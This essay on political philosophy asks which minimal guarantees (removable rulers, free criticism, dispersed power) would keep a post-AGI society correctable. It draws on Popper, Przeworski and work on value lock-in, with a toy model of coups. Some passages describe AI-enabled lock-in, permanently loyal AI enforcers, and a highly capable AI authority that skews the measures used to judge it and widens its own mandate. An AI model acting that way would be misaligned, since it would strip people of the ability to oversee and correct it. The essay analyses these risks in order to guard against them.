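# The minimal procedural guarantees that would keep a post-AGI society correctable

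## What it means for a society to stay correctable

A society is correctable if its members can notice its serious mistakes and undo them without violence. Past political orders made many such mistakes and corrected some of them. Even those that corrected none rarely lasted, because rulers died, heirs quarrelled, neighbours invaded or soldiers stopped obeying. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove most of these sources of change. If so, a mistake built into the next political order could last as long as that order does.

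One response is to work out the right kind of society in advance and build it. Another is to protect only the means by which people find and undo mistakes, without choosing an ideal society. Discussing the second response requires a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, at least as well as they can. A post-AGI order is the political and legal arrangements of a society where AGI exists and does most of the work. A guarantee is a condition, such as free elections, that those in power may not suspend. The core is the smallest set of guarantees that keeps a society correctable. The contents of the core depend on what threatens people's ability to find and undo mistakes.

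### The case for lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which certain values or institutions become impossible to change or persist for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), call that work the best extended discussion of the subject.

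People disagree about what a constitution means after its founders are gone, but a founder with AGI could leave behind an AI system that answers new questions as the founder would have wanted. Digital error correction, which stores data with enough redundancy to detect and repair damaged bits, could preserve that system exactly for millions or even billions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents.

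Institutions have always had to delegate work to people, who have goals of their own. AGI systems could do all of this work instead, and their makers could first test them in simulated situations, including ones that tempt them to misbehave. The systems' goals might still drift as they kept learning. To counter this, the institution could start a fresh copy in its original state whenever it faced a hard decision, and ask that copy what to do. It could also let many copies with slightly different histories vote, so that random drift cancels out. In the extreme case, it could forbid any reasoning that might unsettle the founding values, which would also halt philosophical inquiry.

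That leaves opposition from outside, which the argument rules out only under a strong condition. There must be a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution would have the resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The main remaining threats to it would be an alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

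The three authors argue about what is possible and say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution. They also assume that engineers will solve the open problem of giving AGI the goals they intend. If engineers fail, the authors think misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe mechanisms that a much less exotic regime could use. An authoritarian government could use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters. It could rely on AI supporters, whose loyalty would be far easier to make permanent than that of humans. And AI might let people or states bind themselves to commitments they could never revoke.

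### How far to believe it

The economist Robin Hanson questions the value lock-in argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the book that brought the argument to a wide audience. Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are all roughly immortal, yet their values change a great deal, and software is immortal too, yet it rots. For values to freeze, some power would first have to take over the world. The only way Hanson finds this remotely possible is if a single AI improves itself so fast that it outruns everyone else, which he thinks is unlikely.

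The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because people staff them, while the resets and the voting copies are meant to do without people. The doubt about takeover is harder to answer. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) gives another reason for it in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. If lock-in requires most of the great powers to agree on a common institution, it requires something close to world peace, which Schliesser regards as a utopian premise in an age of climate stress. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, add that no entity in history has been a dominant institution in the required sense. They therefore treat lock-in mainly as a question of how such an institution could arise, with elections, separated powers and individual rights as the obstacles.

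These objections lower the odds of the trillion-year case, but agreement among the powers is only one route to dominance. MacAskill, in a passage Hanson quotes, thinks conquest may well be the most likely route. Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses simulations and mathematical models to study a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that follows its user's past preferences while society's norms change. The main risks it identifies are value lock-in and "normative mode collapse", roughly a shrinking of the range of norms people hold. This work shows one way a society could get stuck without anyone controlling it, though it can't show how real users would behave.

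How long an uncorrectable regime could last also matters less than the debate suggests. Hanson remarks that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years, but that is far too late to help the people living under it. A regime that nobody can correct for two centuries is bad enough to justify precautions, and arguing that one is possible takes much weaker assumptions than arguing that a permanent one is.

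### Reflection, piecemeal reform and viatopia

People who suspect that the next political order will be unusually hard to change, and who do not know which order is best, have to decide what to aim for. The philosopher Karl Popper gave an early answer to the problem of not knowing which order is best in the 1940s, when totalitarian states were the main worry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his distinction between utopian and piecemeal social engineering. Utopian engineers remodel the whole of society to a blueprint. They change so much at once that nobody can trace an effect to its cause, and the power they need makes them hostile to the criticism that would reveal their mistakes. Piecemeal engineers take a concrete problem, such as unemployment, change one institution, watch the result and adjust. Popper valued democracy on similar grounds, as a way to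 get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a closely related outlook protopia. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill argues that both are insufficient for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every domain. Many huge problems would come at the same time, and someone would have to choose among them. For example, society might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. A rule of solving the most urgent problem next does not settle that choice, and may favour quick wins at the expense of the long run.

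MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a different idea, the long reflection. In this stable period, humanity would be safe from catastrophe and would debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Stefan Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 MacAskill spoke of perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, whereas people in the field now take seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough, because AI would do so much of the thinking. Torges objects that although AI can speed up learning, people change their values at a human pace. If so, moral mistakes will take generations to correct however capable AI is, and the conditions for correcting them have to last that long.

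The proposal also faces a political difficulty. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to spend two centuries preparing for such a change would first have to prevent it, probably with bans that a free society would struggle to accept. Goldstein and Salib allow a milder reading, in which liberal societies have already been conducting a long reflection for centuries, but then it is unclear what the proposal adds.

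Viatopia is MacAskill's more general replacement. The word means a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to the position of lost travellers who do not know their destination but do know that they should climb to higher ground. Some of its ingredients are goods that would help a society whatever it wanted, among them material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The others are conditions for steering:

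- keeping a wide variety of futures possible;
- cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values;
- arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time;
- designing decision processes that help people achieve what they value;
- ensuring enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. Its last item fits awkwardly with the other four because it requires closing something, while they keep things open.

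### Fixing something to keep the rest open

MacAskill had already described this problem in the chapter on value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future*, in a passage that Hanson reproduces. He calls it the "lock-in paradox" because people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Without any rules, he argues, the future would not stay open, because the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would win and the rest would disappear.

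The simplest example of a procedural guarantee that researchers on lock-in have offered is a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism. The rule is itself a lock-in, but they suggest it is tolerable because it keeps every other fixed feature of society, and the authority behind it, open to challenge. It also leaves people free to criticise the rule itself. The same technology that could preserve reverence for a particular religion for a million years could also preserve a requirement to make decisions democratically.

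Hanson raises a serious objection to this line of thought. MacAskill suggests, for instance, international norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous. Somebody has to enforce them, and a central body strong enough to restrain every nation is also well placed to impose its own values, so the rules could create the problem they were meant to prevent. A list of guarantees is therefore incomplete unless it settles who enforces them and what happens when the enforcer is wrong.

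The usual way to soften the paradox is to entrench procedures (make them harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change) but not results. Procedural rules, such as "Parliament may repeal any statute by majority vote", govern how people make and revise decisions. Substantive rules, such as "No one shall pay more than a third of their income in tax", dictate what the decisions must be. If a substantive rule turns out to be a mistake, a society that has entrenched it is stuck with it. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Andreas Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) makes a similar recommendation about institutions in general. Since nobody can predict the distant future well, reformers may do better to make institutions good at improving themselves, through experiment and learning, than to pursue a blueprint.

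Goldstein and Salib distinguish the best institutions from the best outcomes, and they use the distinction to argue against viatopia. MacAskill's more formal definition of viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of reaching exactly that threshold, while ordinary liberal institutions would reach 45 per cent of the maximum for certain. If failure is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of 0.2 × 50, or 10 per cent of the maximum, against 45 per cent for the liberal course. Yet only the coup offers any chance of viatopia in the formal sense. The example is a little unfair to MacAskill, since a coup would conflict with most of his steering conditions, but it shows why a standard based only on results gives procedures no independent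 protection.

The line between procedure and substance is not always clear. A rule against banning criticism is substantive in form, because it limits what legislators may enact, but its purpose is to keep a procedure working. Openness is also itself a value that some people reject, as Schliesser (2023) points out in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*. The distinction still sorts most candidates. A rule has a claim to a place in the core if correction would fail without it, not merely because its results are attractive.

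### Four steps of correction

Breaking correction into parts helps show when it would fail. Suppose most jobs have gone and the state pays everyone an income, with an AI system deciding how much. The system underpays people who live in shared households, and the contractor that runs it keeps part of any money the system doesn't pay out.

Before a society can correct a mistake, somebody has to notice it. People who lose money because of the mistake must be able to compare their payments and complain in public, and outsiders must be able to examine the records. Freedom to criticise, organise and inquire helps most directly with this. A right to leave also helps, because steady departures are evidence of trouble even where complaining is dangerous.

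Next, somebody has to propose an alternative. People can know for decades that an arrangement is bad and have nothing to put in its place. The same freedoms matter here, above all the freedom to organise, which lets people turn scattered complaints into a programme. Exit also helps, by letting people try another arrangement elsewhere and show whether it works. Not everyone needs to help design the alternative. Goldstein and Salib observe that voters do not have to recognise the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out.

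Then the society has to decide. To correct an ordinary law or a bad government, it needs a guaranteed power to remove its rulers. If the fault is in the constitution, such as a clause that makes contracts with AI operators permanent, elections alone will not fix it, and the decision depends on the procedure for amending the constitution.

Finally, people have to carry out the change even when those who gain from the error resist. The contractor may withhold data or buy off the officials in charge of the reform. In the worst case, officials who lose an election stay in office. Because votes have to be enforced, this step depends on dispersed power. The people whom the decision hurts must not control the courts, the armed forces, money and computing capacity all at once.

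The lock-in mechanisms affect different steps in this sequence. AI surveillance of dissenters makes it harder to notice errors and propose corrections. Assistants that hold their users to old preferences do the same more gently, because a society may never recognize an error if everyone's assistant treats the question as settled. Irrevocable commitments block the decision. Permanently loyal AI undermines the last step, and this may be the largest break with the past, because rulers who wanted to defy a decision have until now needed the cooperation of clerks and soldiers.

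Correction fails if any one of the four steps fails. For example, a free press can inform a country about its problems, but that isn't enough to correct them if the country has no means of removing its government. A single guarantee therefore can't make up the core unless it serves all four steps.

### The subtraction test

We can use a subtraction test to decide whether a guarantee belongs in the core. The test is a working device made for this purpose, not a term from the literature. We start with a list of guarantees that seems to keep a society correctable, remove one, and keep the rest in full force. We then ask whether some serious error can no longer be undone without violence. If so, the guarantee stays; otherwise, we drop it and repeat the test on the shorter list.

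More than one set of guarantees may pass the test. A set is sufficient if a society that honours those guarantees, and no others on the list, stays correctable. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one guarantee makes it insufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that a set is sufficient if and only if it contains free inquiry and at least one of two other guarantees, the power to remove rulers and the right to leave for a well-run neighbour. Then free inquiry forms a minimal set with either of the other two. In a society with the power to remove rulers, people who discover an error vote the government out. In a society with the right to leave, they leave until the government gives way. These two guarantees are substitutes, and free inquiry is the only guarantee that both minimal sets share.

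Two guarantees may each be removable on their own but not together. In the example, one can remove either B or C from {A, B, C} without harm, but removing both leaves only {A}, under which everyone may point out the error but nobody can do anything about it. Guarantees therefore have to be removed one at a time, with a new test after each removal, and the order of removal can determine which minimal set remains. Minimal sets can also differ in size, and the smallest may not be the easiest to maintain.

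All this assumes that an extra guarantee never does harm. That is usually reasonable, but a guarantee that gives another body a veto could make a society less correctable by letting that body block reforms at the fourth step.

The test can more easily show that a guarantee is needed than that it is unnecessary. A single error that the remaining guarantees cannot undo is enough to show that the missing one was needed. Failure to think of such an error is much weaker evidence that the guarantee is unnecessary, because a future society's worst mistakes may be ones that nobody has yet imagined. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper similarly thought that science aims to eliminate false theories more than to establish true ones. The result also depends on the society being tested. A list of guarantees that is sufficient where the army consists of people may fail where it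 consists of machines that never refuse an order. A minimal set also has no redundancy, so if one guarantee lapses, the society is no longer correctable. The drafters of a real constitution would therefore have reason to protect somewhat more than the minimum.

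## Removing rulers without violence

Popper came close to equating democracy with the power to remove rulers. If he was right, the core might need only that one guarantee, so it makes sense to start by examining how much it can do alone.

### Popper's question and Deutsch's extension

*On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay Popper wrote for the magazine Der Spiegel, divides states into just two kinds, according to whether their people can get rid of the government without bloodshed. Popper thought political philosophers from Plato to Marx were asking the wrong question when they asked whether the wisest, the people or the workers should rule. The official name of the state doesn't matter. East Germany called itself a democratic republic but wasn't one, while Britain and Denmark are monarchies and very good democracies. In Popper's view, the people never rule anywhere, and their part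 is to dismiss the governments that do. The threat of dismissal also gives a government a strong incentive to keep people content, which it loses once it knows it is safe.

The change of question matters to anyone designing an order that might last, because someone who believes they have found the right ruler has no reason to provide for that ruler's removal and some reason to prevent it. The same temptation will arise with an AI system that governs better than any politician. Popper's question of whether people can get rid of their ruler still applies to such a system, however good it is.

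The physicist David Deutsch extends Popper's criterion from rulers to policies. He proposes judging institutions by how well they correct mistakes, which includes removing bad policies as well as bad leaders, in a passage from his book that Kagach reproduces in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2021), he says that correcting errors matters much more than avoiding them at the start. He also warns that voting does little good in isolation, because where a country imposes it without other institutions of criticism, 51 per cent of the people will vote to dispossess the other 49.

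Deutsch's version covers a case that Popper's misses, in which voters remove the rulers but the mistake remains. *Throwing the rascals out* (Quinn, 2015) describes one in New Zealand. The Labour Party took office in 1984 and introduced free-market reforms that its manifesto had not mentioned. In 1990 voters removed it in a landslide and elected the National Party, which had promised to slow the reforms down but then sped them up. New Zealand met Popper's criterion because a government had lost and left, but it did badly by Deutsch's because voters who disliked the policy had changed only the people in charge of it.

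Deutsch's standard is closer to what a society wants, but it is harder to turn into a guarantee. People disagree about which policies are bad, so a constitution can't set a date for their removal the way it can set a date on which a government must face dismissal. A single rule can protect the removal of a ruler, but removing a policy takes all four steps of correction and so depends on the whole core.

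Kuypers (2026), in *The Cost of Bad Rulers*, also extends Popper. Because a peaceful system can still be slow and wasteful, Kuypers wants institutions that minimise the whole burden of replacing bad decision-makers, including delay and waste as well as violence. This makes removability a matter of degree. A British prime minister who loses the confidence of Parliament can lose office without a general election, while Americans rely more on Congress and the courts to restrain a president who stays in office.

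### The dispute over electoral systems

People who accept Popper's criterion still disagree about how to hold elections. Under plurality voting, also called first past the post, the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat, and two large parties usually dominate. Under proportional representation (PR), parties win seats in proportion to their votes, which tends to produce more parties and coalition governments.

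In his Der Spiegel essay, Popper argued to German readers, who lived under proportional representation, that the system makes it harder for voters to judge and remove a government. No party in a coalition is fully responsible for what the government did, so voters don't know whom to blame. A governing party that loses its majority will probably still be the largest party, and it can stay in office by taking on a small partner, even if most voters wanted it out. The small partner can later bring the government down and form another with the opposition, without a new election. With two parties, a heavy defeat is unmistakable, and the losers have to work out what they did wrong.

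Deutsch agrees, and calls the British system the most error-correcting possible. Cowen replied that coalition partners monitor one another and know more than voters. Deutsch answered that coalition politics turns into bargaining over what to offer the next partner, and that nobody can settle such questions by comparing countries because there is no control group.

Quinn challenges Popper by Popper's own standard, whether voters can dismiss a bad government. Voters in a two-party system can dismiss a government only by installing its one rival, so a bad government is safe as long as the rival looks worse. In Britain, unemployment rose from 1.3 million to 3.2 million between 1979 and early 1983 under Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives, while the Labour opposition moved sharply to the left. Many centrist voters turned to a third force, the SDP-Liberal Alliance, which won 25.4 per cent of the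 vote in 1983 but only 23 seats. Labour won 27.6 per cent and 209 seats. The Conservatives gained 58 seats even though their share of the vote fell by 1.5 points.

In New Zealand's 1993 election, National's vote fell from 47.8 to 35.1 per cent, yet the party won 50 of the 99 seats. On the same day, voters chose by 54 to 46 per cent to adopt proportional representation (PR). Quinn argues that PR also lets dissatisfied voters make the governing party share power with a partner that keeps it in check. He grants that coalitions make it harder to tell who is responsible and that a party can lose many votes and remain in government.

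Popper partly admits the problem. He writes that the opposition should be as strong as possible, since voters may otherwise have to let a bad government carry on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he ignored the United States' frequent periods of divided government, when one party holds the presidency and another a chamber of Congress, which also make it hard for voters to assign blame. In *Guarding Against Minority Rule*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that plurality voting can turn an authoritarian party's minority of votes into a majority of seats, and that proportional representation contains such parties better. Their critic Michael Meyer-Resende, in an exchange presented in the Journal of Democracy's *When Should the Majority Rule*, warns that a voting system that works in Germany or India may suit Britain or the United States less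 well.

Plurality voting lets voters dismiss a government more clearly when they find the alternative acceptable, and proportional representation gives them a useful option when they don't. This dispute is a good reason to leave the electoral system out of the core guarantees. The core should protect a determined majority's ability to dismiss the government, and ordinary reform can deal with the voting method. New Zealanders, for example, used a referendum to change how they elect their parliament.

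### Why losers leave office

None of this explains why a defeated government would leave office, since its members usually still command the police and the army when the votes are counted.

The best-known answer comes from the political scientist Adam Przeworski. *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) defends the view that democracy is just a system where competitive elections select the rulers. Przeworski argues that elections let people settle conflicts without killing each other, and that this would make democracy worth defending even if nobody could improve it. He does not claim that elections also bring justice, equality or wise policy.

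To isolate the effect, he imagines a country that tosses a coin to decide whether the government stays. Citizens have no influence over the result, and rulers have no electoral reason to behave well. The losers may still accept the toss, because fighting would hurt them and another toss is coming. The winners may agree to hold the next toss because refusing would provoke a revolt. If both sides expect to do better by taking turns than by fighting, neither has a reason to break the rules, and they need no outside enforcer. If a rebellion would hurt both sides enough, winners will also stop short of taking everything while in office.

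The two sides could instead sign a permanent agreement that divides everything according to their strength. Przeworski thinks this would fail because nobody can write a contract that covers every future situation. Whoever decides the cases that the contract leaves open can use those decisions to grow stronger, until they no longer have to honour the contract. So the two sides settle what they can in advance and take turns deciding the rest. An AI system that answers every question the founders left open, as in the case for lock-in, would hold this power too.

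Przeworski thinks voting helps keep the peace in a way that tossing a coin would not. If people are roughly equal in strength, a count of votes is also a rough forecast of who would win a civil war, so the losers learn that they would probably lose that too. *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results* (2024) argues that this kind of self-interest is enough to explain obedience, without any appeal to a democratic culture. But Przeworski concedes in the earlier essay that once war becomes professional and technical, votes no longer indicate who would win a fight, although they still show who is angry and about what.

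### When a loser accepts defeat: a worked example

In a simplified version of this reasoning, a party has just lost an election, and holding office is worth 1 per term. If the party accepts the result, it gets nothing this term and has a chance p of winning each later election. A benefit that arrives one term later is worth d times as much today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient party. If the party tries to seize power instead, it loses c whether or not it succeeds. It has a probability q of succeeding and ruling permanently, and if it fails it never holds office again.

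Obeying is worth dp + d²p + d³p and so on, which adds up to dp/(1 − d). Permanent rule starting now is worth 1/(1 − d), so the attempt to seize it is worth q/(1 − d) − c. Obeying is at least as good when

dp/(1 − d) ≥ q/(1 − d) − c.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

q ≤ dp + c(1 − d).

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, permanent rule is worth 10 and obeying is worth 4.5. If a party that tries to seize power loses the value of two terms in office, whether or not the attempt succeeds, it will obey if its chance of success is at most 0.65. The table gives this limit for other cases.

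| Case | p | d | c | Highest q at which the loser obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly seizure | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Cheap seizure | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Poor chances in later elections | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Very patient loser | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.515 |

Automated force could raise q, because a party whose machines obey it has fewer soldiers to win over, and lower c, because it risks fewer of its supporters' lives. At q = 0.95 and the original values of p and d, the loser would obey only if a seizure did it at least as much harm as losing five terms in office.

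Because c is the cost of a coup divided by the value of holding office, raising the value of office has the same effect as lowering the cost of a coup. If AI makes the state ten times more valuable to whoever controls it, c drops from 2 to 0.2 and the limit falls from 0.65 to 0.47, even though a coup is as hard as before.

Automation could also help. If the machines obey only the lawful winner of an election, q is close to zero for everyone else, and losers will comply even when their prospects are poor. Removing rulers therefore depends on who commands the machines and on what leverage citizens keep once nobody needs their labour. Both issues belong with the dispersal of power. The numbers here are invented, and the model leaves out conscience, foreign intervention and half-successful coups, but it still helps show which changes make obedience less likely.

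### The historical record

Peaceful removal of rulers is much rarer than people in old democracies tend to assume. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) analyses about 3,000 elections held since 1788. The first change of party through an election came in the United States in 1801. Sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had still never had one by 2008.

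In an unbroken run of elections, the first change of rulers came after nine elections on average, the second after 3.4 more, and the third after another 2.3. First changes are rare partly because incumbents seldom lose, and partly because those who do lose often refuse to leave office. Przeworski attributes these refusals to fear. A Polish communist reformer told him that what mattered was "not whether we would win or lose but what we would lose". Rulers who expect prison or exile will not risk an election, and they can't know what to expect until somebody has lost and come to no harm.

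If defeat in the worked example also brings a one-off punishment as bad as losing three terms in office, the limit on q falls by 3(1 − d), from 0.65 to 0.35. Protecting rulers from revenge after they lose office therefore makes them easier to remove, although it may also let some escape punishment they deserve.

Once a country has changed governments by election several times, the practice seems to hold. Chile's electoral system broke down in 1973 after five changes of government and Italy's in 1922 after six. Przeworski puts the point of safety between five and nine changes, depending on whether one counts cases such as France in 1940, when Germany had invaded. But few countries have got that far, and those that have may owe their stability to other advantages. The pattern is also weak evidence of how parties would behave if the stakes suddenly changed. They learned to accept defeat when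 they had fairly little to lose, and they would have more to lose if the state controlled most of an automated economy. Since 2008, the main worry has been elected governments that tilt elections without abolishing them.

Przeworski's 1999 essay lists some of those other advantages. No democracy in his data had fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, when income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices. This is encouraging for a post-AGI society, which would presumably be far richer, though its wealth would come from machines, while the wealth in his data came largely from people's work. Democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the seats. They lasted longest when the head of government changed every two to five years, so making removal as easy as possible, as Kuypers recommends, could go too far.

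### Do voters punish the right rulers?

Popper's point about incentives assumes that voters punish governments for governing badly. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often punish them for bad luck. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. President Woodrow Wilson had no control over the attacks, but they estimate that the attacks reduced his vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November.

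In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the claim using every recorded fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they analysed the 1916 data in other reasonable ways. They also ran the same analysis on states and elections without shark attacks, and found "effects" of similar size often enough that the original result could easily have been chance. Achen and Bartels defended their finding in a reply, but Fowler and Hall have the better evidence on this example.

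Achen and Bartels also support their wider complaint with separate evidence that voters give too much weight to the economy in the months before an election and too little to the rest of the term. A government can exploit this by timing a boom for those months.

This damages some parts of Popper's case more than others. Suppose each new government has an even chance of being good or bad, and voters dismiss governments half the time regardless of their record. A bad government then has a 0.25 chance of being replaced by a good one each term, so a spell of bad government lasts four terms on average, whereas it would never end if nobody could dismiss the government. If voters do slightly better, dismissing bad governments 60 per cent of the time and good ones 40 per cent, the average bad spell shortens to 3.3 terms, and the country has good government 60 per cent of the time instead of half.

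The power to remove rulers protects a society from permanent misrule even if voters choose almost blindly, provided that some of the alternatives are better. This fits Popper's position, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, never relied on a well-informed public. His claim that the threat of dismissal makes governments behave well is more open to doubt, because it requires voters' anger to depend at least partly on what the government did.

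### Rotation, term limits and rulers who do not age

Some constitutions limit a ruler's time in office even if voters still support him. The oldest surviving Greek law on stone, the Dreros inscription, is a term limit. It bars a man who has been *kosmos*, a chief magistrate, from holding the office again for ten years (Santos Campos 2024, *The Semi-Future Democracy*).

In *The Rotation of Power in Constitutional Democracies*, the constitutional lawyer Antonios Kouroutakis argues that rotation should be a constitutional principle in its own right, not just a result of elections. He describes two ways politicians can prevent it while elections continue. Those in power may rewrite the electoral rules, capture oversight bodies or abuse emergency powers. Or the main parties may act as a cartel, for instance by agreeing on an electoral threshold that keeps newcomers out. He proposes that courts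 scrutinize such changes more closely and ask whether today's winners would still have a realistic chance of losing.

Term limits appeal because incumbents are hard to beat. By Przeworski's figures, presidents who can and do run again win about two times in three, and most presidents leave because of a term limit, not because they have lost. But term limits remove good rulers along with bad ones, and a president who can't stand again has less reason to please voters. A lifetime ban can also give a leader more reason to seize power. In the worked example, a leader whom the constitution bars for life and who cares only about personal power has p = 0. With d = 0.9 and c = 2, that leader steps down only if the chance of a successful seizure is 0.2 or less. A leader still has something to wait for if the ban is temporary, like the one at Dreros, or if their party can win again under someone else.

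Death has always ended a ruler's time in power when nothing else did. Medicine might one day change that, and so might an AI successor of the kind described in the case for lock-in. In the example, a longer life means a higher d, since future terms are worth more to someone who will live to enjoy them. With c = 2, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit from 0.65 to 0.515, because the cost of the coup stays the same while the prize lasts longer. As d approaches 1, that cost stops mattering, and the loser only compares the chance of a successful coup with the chance of winning an election.

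Term limits would also need careful wording. The Dreros law applies to "the same man". If a departing president can hand the office to an AI system trained on the president's own judgments, a modern version would have to count the two as one office-holder. Courts can overturn even well-written limits, as they have in several countries.

### AI systems with final authority

An AI system might also hold power in its own name. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a system far more capable than any human institution. A constitution gives it authority over one limited area, people can override it, and its mandate must be renewed periodically. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

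Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might fail to follow the AI system's reasoning. It may be opaque, which better tools for inspecting AI systems could fix, or it may be incomprehensible to humans even with full access. Rost expects the second, because the system's advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

People already live under experts they don't fully understand. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers, and replace them when their terms end. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that the checks would all fail at once for a vastly more capable system, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance.

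Popper's criterion applies better than most theories of democracy to rulers whose reasoning people can't understand, because people need only judge a government's results to dismiss it. Rost discusses a similar idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that people can have good reason to follow an authority with a good track record even if they can't reconstruct its thinking. But a very capable system may influence the measures by which people judge it, and may change society so much that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it.

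The AI system that sets everyone's income, from the earlier example, is a fairly easy case because people know what they receive and whether they can live on it. Removing such a system would still take some preparation. Someone other than the system or its contractor would have to collect the figures on poverty and payments. The authority to set incomes would have to expire on a fixed date unless people voted to renew it. People would also have to be able to switch the system off without its cooperation. Rost argues more generally that a legal power to override is of little use if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

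Voters would also need a replacement. Quinn's argument about two-party systems applies more strongly here, since voters will keep a system they distrust if the only alternative is that nobody gets paid. A rival system, built by different people and tested regularly on the same cases, would give them a choice. So would keeping enough trained staff to run a simpler scheme by hand. Both cost money and will look wasteful while the main system works well.

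Expiry dates on power have a mixed history. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned within sixteen days. Rost attributes the office's success to conditions that might not hold for an AI system. The dictator was only somewhat more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and faced consequences if he refused. Rost also expects a successful system's mandate to grow, as legislatures give it new tasks because it did the old ones well. In a crisis, it may act beyond its powers and win approval afterwards. Each extension may be democratic, but together they could leave people with no alternative to the system.

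In some areas people can't judge even the results, for example when a decision's effects take fifty years to appear. A vote on whether to keep the system then comes close to Przeworski's coin toss. Regular rotation between independently built systems would still prevent any one of them from ruling permanently, but it would not favour the better ones, and it would not help if they all shared the same flaw. Rost suggests restricting an AI system's authority to areas where people can assess outcomes. Kuypers similarly concludes that parents should use their power with great restraint because children can hardly replace them. In other areas the system could advise while people decide. Rost discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly let judges consult a secret algorithm's risk scores but not base a sentence on them alone.

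### Applying the subtraction test

Suppose a society keeps every guarantee except the power to remove rulers. A council governs for life. Anyone may criticise the council or leave the society, the courts and the army are independent of the council, and the constitution has an amendment procedure. The council refuses to correct the underpayment of people in shared households.

Criticism makes the mistake public but doesn't oblige the council to act. Independent courts can block the council's actions, but the problem here is its failure to act, and courts can't govern in its place. Departures would put pressure on a council that needed people's work or taxes, but much less on one supported by machines. The amendment procedure helps only if citizens can use it without the council's consent, in which case they can also use it to dismiss the council and so already have the power to remove rulers.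 Without that power, the mistake can last as long as the council does, so the power stays on the list of minimal guarantees.

At minimum, whoever holds final authority, whether a person, a party or an AI system, must hold it for a limited period and lose it unless people who are free to refuse renew it. Those who lose must keep their liberty and a fair chance of returning. These guarantees don't need to specify an electoral system, because a society that can dismiss its government can also change the way it votes. Lifetime term limits are unnecessary for a similar reason, at least where incumbents can really lose. Expiry by default matters more for AI systems, because voters will find it harder to judge when one has failed.

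Popper's single criterion is therefore necessary, but it can't be the whole core. A government that is allowed to silence its critics can hold regular elections with little risk of losing. Przeworski himself accepts, in *Who decides what is democratic* (2024), that even the minimal conception of democracy is "not so 'minimal'", because free and fair elections require civil and political rights, neutral electoral officials and a stable legal system.

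## Freedom to criticise, organise and inquire

Voters can punish a government only for failures they know about, and the government usually has little reason to tell them. When the AI system in the earlier example underpays people in shared households, the officials in charge may not know, and the contractor who profits has good reason to stay quiet. Correction has to start with complaints from the households.

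### The argument from fallibility

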